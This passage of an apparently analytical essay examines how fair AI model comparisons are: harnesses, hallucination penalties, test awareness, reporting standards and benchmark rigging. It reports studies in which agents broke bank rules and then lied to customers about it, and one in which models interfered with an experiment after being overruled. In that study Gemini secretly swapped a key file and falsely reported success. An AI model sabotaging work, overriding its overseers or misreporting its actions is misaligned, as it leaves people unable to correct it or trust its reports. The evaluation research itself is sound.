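A's score is 27 − 3*c* and B's is 63 − 27*c*, so the two are equal when *c* is 1.5. B is better for someone who can easily check an answer and loses little when it is wrong. A is better for medical or legal questions, where an error may do far more harm than a correct answer does good. The benchmark's makers have to choose a value for *c*, or publish both rates and let readers choose.

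Real models show the same trade-off, even when they come from the same company. On PersonQA, a test about public figures, OpenAI found that o3 was more accurate than its predecessor o1 (59% versus 47%) but also hallucinated more often (33% versus 16%). If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o3 scores higher than o1 only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the credit for a right one.

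Declining is most useful when a model declines the questions it would have got wrong. The evidence that Claude did so is mixed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude's ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's, even though Claude answered far fewer questions and could have answered only those it was most likely to get right. On music and entertainment, Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the questions and got only a quarter of the rest right. SimpleQA also uses questions chosen because they were hard for ChatGPT, which makes the comparison a little less even.

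Tool access may matter more than any of this. OpenAI switched off web browsing to provoke errors, and suggests that the models did badly partly because they were trained on the assumption that they could look things up. With browsing on, the questions were almost trivial for current models. The contrast between a cautious lab and a careless one may therefore be much weaker for people who use the models with a search tool. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, still took the contrast seriously, and suggests in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that OpenAI's models should decline more questions and Anthropic's fewer.

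### One bank and five harnesses

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) varied the harness in a test of rule-following. Four openly available models worked as customer-service agents in a simulated bank, following a 40-section manual with rules on such things as the time limit for cancelling a loan and the size of refunds. Each model handled 156 cases in each harness, and a program checked its actions. A case counted as correct only if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden, so a model couldn't score well by refusing every customer.

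The basic harness let the model call one tool at a time with the whole manual in view. In the others, the bank's software looked up the customer's details in advance, the model had to search for the relevant rules, the prompt included a long customer history, or a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it took effect. These are the shares of correct cases, in per cent:

| Model | Basic | Advance lookup | Search | Long history | Reviewer |
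|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 89.7 | 91.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3 | 93.6 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Qwen ranked first with the reviewer, scoring 1.3 points more than Gemma. When it had to search for the rules, it ranked last and scored 7.6 points less than Gemma. Qwen's setup advantage from the reviewer, relative to Gemma, was therefore 8.9 points.

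Qwen's drop in score is fairly certain, because the 95% intervals for its best and worst scores (89–96% and 75–87%) don't overlap. Its rank is much less certain, because it led Gemma by two cases out of 156 with the reviewer, and the intervals of neighbouring models overlapped in every harness. Huyut's test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the harnesses affected all four models alike. Huyut calls the result suggestive, which seems right.

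The scores also may not measure a tendency to break rules. Most failures involved dates. A customer gave the date they had signed a loan agreement, and the model miscounted the days since. No harness fixed this, and the reviewer didn't help with loan cancellations, probably because it made the same mistake. Qwen's poor result with search may likewise reflect trouble finding the rules more than readiness to break them. A bank would want to avoid both kinds of failure, but they are different evidence about a lab's safety training.

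Changing the system prompt had only a small effect. When the prompt said that the bank rated its assistant on customer satisfaction and sales, and the customer was also impatient, violations rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The choice of what to grade mattered more. In 26% of the cases with a violation, two judge models agreed that the agent had denied to the customer what it had just done. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. A grader who saw only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The figure is approximate because the customer's second message followed a script that assumed a refusal, which may have prompted the denial.

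Earlier studies disagree about how much harnesses affect safety scores. Huyut cites a study of six models by Gringras in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation, far less than the choice of benchmark. The study still found large effects for particular models, which an average can hide. Hu and colleagues found that coding agents took harmful actions at nearly the same rate in three harnesses, but Liu and colleagues found that the same model's safety differed between its developer's harness and a shared one.

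### Models that suspect a test

People behave better when they know an inspector is watching, and a model might too. If some models recognise tests more often than others, the same scenario is in effect a different test for each of them. The observed rate of bad behaviour is a mixture:

> observed rate = *s* × rate when suspicious + (1 − *s*) × rate when not suspicious

Suppose two models misbehave in 20% of the runs in which they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If one suspects a test in 60% of runs and the other in 5%, testers will observe misbehaviour rates of 8% and 19%. The more suspicious model will look more than twice as safe, although the two would behave identically in real use if neither suspected a test there.

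The suspicion rates in that example are not far-fetched. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models from six companies with Petri, which Anthropic describes as an open-source tool for automated auditing. A Petri auditor is an AI agent that plays out a scenario with the tested model over many turns. In one scenario the model worked as a research agent at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment that would strip out part of another model's capacity for introspection, and its manager had overruled it. GPT-5.5 then read each transcript and sorted the outcomes. These are some of the results, out of 20 runs per model:

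| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered openly | Voiced suspicion of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 0–2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 0–2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 0–2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 0–2 |

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's key file with one full of zeros, so that training appeared to work but removed nothing. It then reported success, and disclosed the swap only when the manager asked directly.

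Gemini voiced the most suspicion and also behaved worst, the opposite of what the inspector theory predicts. Suspicion made little difference across Gemini's runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. A tester therefore can't correct a score by assuming that suspicion improves behaviour. A model may also treat an obvious test as a game in which its actions don't matter. These counts include only suspicion that a model put into words, so the other companies' models may have low figures partly because they write less of it down.

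The rate depends on the scenario as well as the model. For example, Apollo Research saw signs of suspicion in GPT-5.5 when a high score could have unwelcome consequences, but saw none in the comparison samples.

Lynch and colleagues warn that their results are "not a broad model ranking". They refined the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another company's model may only mean that they hadn't found a version of the scenario in which it would interfere. With only 20 runs, a model that never secretly interfered could also have a true rate of up to about 16%, on a 95% interval. Even so, there is a clear gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ten models that never interfered.

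The ranking among the other models depends on what counts as bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 never interfered secretly, but it was one of the worst models when all unauthorised interference was counted. Open interference is less dangerous because the team can undo it, but an agent that overrides its manager in 13 of 20 runs is still not following instructions.

### Who runs the comparison

A shared tool such as Petri, which anyone can run on any company's models, removes some of the differences between labs' in-house tests. Someone still has to decide who writes the scenarios and which models act as auditor and judge. In this case, a team that included Anthropic staff made those choices and used a judge from OpenAI.

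After the 2025 exercise, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said he hoped such exchanges would become regular. The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies negotiated over another agreement to test each other's models. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the idea for unknown reasons. One plausible reason Ehsan suggests is that a tester learns where a rival's model fails and could use its answers to train a cheaper copy. Another is that a company might face heavy liability if it released a model after a competitor's written warning and something went wrong.

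Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside evaluators in. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This could reduce the problem of evaluators testing models they don't know well, since METR will be able to learn from both companies' staff how their models work best.

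However, these projects aren't designed to rank the labs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. A test could detect these behaviours well in GPT models and still treat Claude unfairly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes monitoring models during training and in use, in addition to fixed tests and adversarial audits. Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios, but each lab's users give its models different work, so a difference in how often two labs' models misbehave could come from the users as much as from the models.

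## Ways to make a comparison fair, and what each one costs

Anyone who compares two models can give both the same setup or give each the setup that suits it best. In its May 2026 guidance for outside testers, OpenAI recommends choosing according to the claim that the tester wants to make:

| Claim | Recommended harness |
|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly build for it |
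| The model's safeguards work | One that carries out the strongest attack the expected attackers could mount |
| Model A is better than model B | One harness for both, or a set fixed in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget |

A tester who gives each model its own best harness is comparing whole systems, and OpenAI asks testers to label the results as system comparisons. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. It also warns that testers who adapt the harness to each model can end up tuning it to the benchmark.

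### A shared harness that one competitor built

OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue against using any company's product this way, because a rival model's score would partly reflect how well that model works with software designed for another.

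The best evidence on this comes from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 everyday work tasks, such as updating business records and repairing code. A program checked the finished files and gave partial credit. On these tasks Codex, OpenAI's own harness, gave OpenAI's models no visible advantage. All three scored slightly lower in it than they averaged across the seven harnesses.

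Seven of the models also did 26 tasks involving images or other material besides text, where the choice of harness mattered far more:

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.5 | 50.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 71.2 | 76.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.1 | 72.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol led Kimi by 40.7 points in Codex but trailed it by 12.0 in OpenClaw, a shift of 52.7 points between the two setups. Each model tried each task only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large shift. GLM-5.3-Flash did better in Codex than any model from Codex's own maker, so Codex doesn't simply favour its maker's models.

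Zhu and colleagues prefer a general-purpose harness, such as Hugging Face's smolagents, that no model company built around its own product. They want to number its versions and directly compare only scores from the same version. This would stop a developer from gaining an advantage through a better harness, but the shared harness could still happen to suit the way one model tends to work.

A general harness can't be identical for every model. Google's interface, for example, rejects tool descriptions that contain a certain keyword, and OpenAI's rejects inputs of unspecified type. The tester has to limit the tools to what every company's interface accepts or write a separate version for each. A general harness may also understate what all the models can do, as happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on software repairs.

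### Ten tries against one

Giving each model its best setup avoids these problems only if somebody searches equally hard for each. Suppose that changing the setup makes a model's score vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the scores follow a bell curve. A developer who tries several setups and reports the best one can expect this gain over the average:

| Independent tries | Expected gain |
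|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

A developer that tries ten setups for its own model and one for a rival's therefore gains about 3.1 points without improving the model. If the variation is only noise, the gain will disappear when someone repeats the test. If the winning setup suits the model, users who adopt it will benefit, but the comparison is still unfair because the rival might have gained as much from the same search.

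A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic. For nine of the ten models that Yao and colleagues tested, the standard deviation across harnesses was between 1.4 and 3.0 points. Less than 2 points separated the average scores of the second-place and eighth-place models. An extra 3.1 points would have lifted DeepSeek V4 Flash from eighth to second.

Giving each model the same number of tries doesn't always make the search fair. If one model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and another's have 4, the best of ten tries adds 3.1 points to the first and 6.2 to the second. Reporting the best score therefore favours the model whose scores vary more.

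A better safeguard is to choose the setup on one group of tasks and report the score on another. Yao and colleagues tested this by comparing two policies, picking a single harness for all ten models or picking one for each model. They chose the harnesses using some of the tasks and scored both policies on the rest. They kept tasks with the same scoring template in the same group, so that near-copies couldn't appear in both groups.

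When each model used its own best harness, scores over the full set of tasks averaged about 1.1 points higher than when every model used OpenCode, the best single harness. On tasks that were not used to choose the harnesses, the difference was between −0.14 and +0.14 points, so nearly all of the original gain apparently came from picking winners after the fact. But when only perfectly completed tasks counted, giving each model its own harness raised the success rate by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points, and the gain appeared in all 20 repetitions of the experiment.

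A well-chosen shared harness therefore hardly lowered these models' average scores as a group, though a particular model could still score lower. Testing on separate tasks removes the advantage of a lucky choice, but it doesn't help a model whose testers never tried the setup that would have suited it, and it leaves fewer tasks for the final score.

### Several harnesses and several prompts

OpenAI's other option for comparisons, a fixed set of harnesses, lets testers measure the advantage a model gets from its setup. In a *crossed design*, every model runs in every harness, so testers can calculate the interaction between each model and each harness.

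In Yao and colleagues' tests, for example, Kimi K3 was a typical model and Claude Code was a slightly better than average harness. But Kimi K3 scored 60.0 in Claude Code, about 7 points less than you would expect from their separate averages.

The result depends on which models and harnesses the tester includes. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but only 25.9 in Goose, where it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. This pulled down Goose's average and made other models look unusually well suited to it. Without Qwen, GLM-5.3-Flash's interaction with Goose falls from +4.6 points to +1.9.

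A crossed design makes any single harness less important, but the average still depends on which harnesses the evaluator includes. Across all seven, Gemma 4 31B leads Qwen by 4.4 points. Without Goose and Nanobot, the two harnesses in which Qwen did worst, Qwen leads by 2.7.

Running every combination is also expensive. At official prices, Yao and colleagues' tests of the eight paid models cost roughly $4,000 in total, about seven times as much as testing those models in one average-priced harness. Separating the interactions from noise would require running everything twice, doubling the cost.

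Testers can do the same with prompts, which usually takes less computing because a question needs only one reply. *State of What Art?* (2024) reports a test of 16 models with many paraphrases of each instruction. On most tasks, the top three models with the original wording were not the same three that led on average across the paraphrases, or with each model's best paraphrase. Models based on Meta's LLaMA kept up with models based on Google's T5 when each used its best prompt, but they tended to have lower average scores because they failed almost completely on many paraphrases.

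The best-prompt score is useful to a company that can test different wordings and build the best one into a product, but like any best-of-many score, it favours erratic models. The average is more useful when the public will phrase requests in their own way. Neither score corrects a faulty scoring rule, which Hua and colleagues blamed for much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

When researchers know what causes an advantage, they can sometimes remove or reduce it directly. In Atari games, sticky actions, which randomly repeat the player's previous action, made memorised moves unreliable, but they don't fix other weaknesses in the benchmark. Training every model on the same practice questions before a test reduces the benefit of earlier practice, but researchers need permission to train every model.

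### Reporting the setup

An easier remedy is for testers to publish what they did. This doesn't remove any advantage that comes from the setup, but it lets readers avoid comparing scores from different setups and helps other researchers repeat the test. OpenAI wants reports to describe the claim, the tasks, the system, the budget, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and how they checked for problems such as cheating.

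*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns similar advice into a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For the elicitation criterion, a report must at least describe the prompts, the sampling method, and any tools or harness. For full credit, it must also give time or token limits and settings such as temperature. Another criterion calls for results under alternative conditions, or a statement that the developer didn't try any. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body that vouches for it publicly. The checklist rates only the reporting, so a badly designed test can still get full marks.

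In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of the standard's creators, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, while the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three gave full details of elicitation. All three came out before the standard existed, so the study provides a baseline but doesn't show whether companies later complied.

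One of their examples shows that a reader who knows a test's settings may still need a second test to learn how much those settings affect the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving laboratory problems in virology, and stated that the models had to pick one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended asking for all the correct answers, which is harder. Under that rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 led by 9 points instead of tying. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may account for some of the change.

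More recent evidence suggests that missing details are normal. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the temperature, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of these details and the developers' reports included none. The data came from a shared collection that volunteers help to fill, so some of the missing details may be in the original reports.

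Few benchmark results have an independent check. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. In about half of the groups of results that came from several organisations, scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold.

Reporting costs little compared with running the tests, but developers may be reluctant to reveal commercially valuable methods, and the existing standards are voluntary. In January 2026, the US government published draft guidance on running and reporting benchmarks, which is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft to public comment.

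### Averages that are harder to manipulate

The rule for combining tasks into one score also affects how much a model gains from doing very well on a few tasks. Suppose model X scores 60 on each of ten tasks and model Y scores 65 on each. If X's developer raises its score to 100 on two tasks, X's average becomes 68 and it takes first place. If the leaderboard instead counts how many tasks each model wins, X has to beat Y on five tasks to tie and six to take first place.

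Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, analysed real leaderboards this way, using the theory of rigged elections. Each task is a voter that ranks the models, and a developer that trains on a task's answers is bribing that voter to put its model first. They calculated the smallest number of tasks each model would have to train on to reach the top. These are the medians across models:

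| Way of combining tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task. It was the hardest rule to manipulate because a huge gain on one task counts for no more than narrowly passing every rival. The researchers also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under this rule, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since ordinary software solved the problem for both benchmarks.

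The calculation assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score and harms nothing else, which makes cheating look easier than it is. It also treats all models alike, although those already near the top need far fewer tasks. On MMLU, 14% of the models could take first place by training on five or fewer subjects if the leaderboard ranked them by average score, compared with 5% if it ranked them by win rate. With only 22 models, these percentages are very uncertain.

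Gordienko and colleagues studied leaked answers, but their reasoning should also apply to a setup that gives one model a large boost on a few tasks. Ranking models by win rate would limit the benefit of that boost. It would be much less effective when an answer format or harness helps a model a little on every task, because small gains can win many close comparisons. With win rates, adding or removing a third model can also change the order of two others. Partly for that reason, Stanford's HELM project, which had originally used win rates, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.
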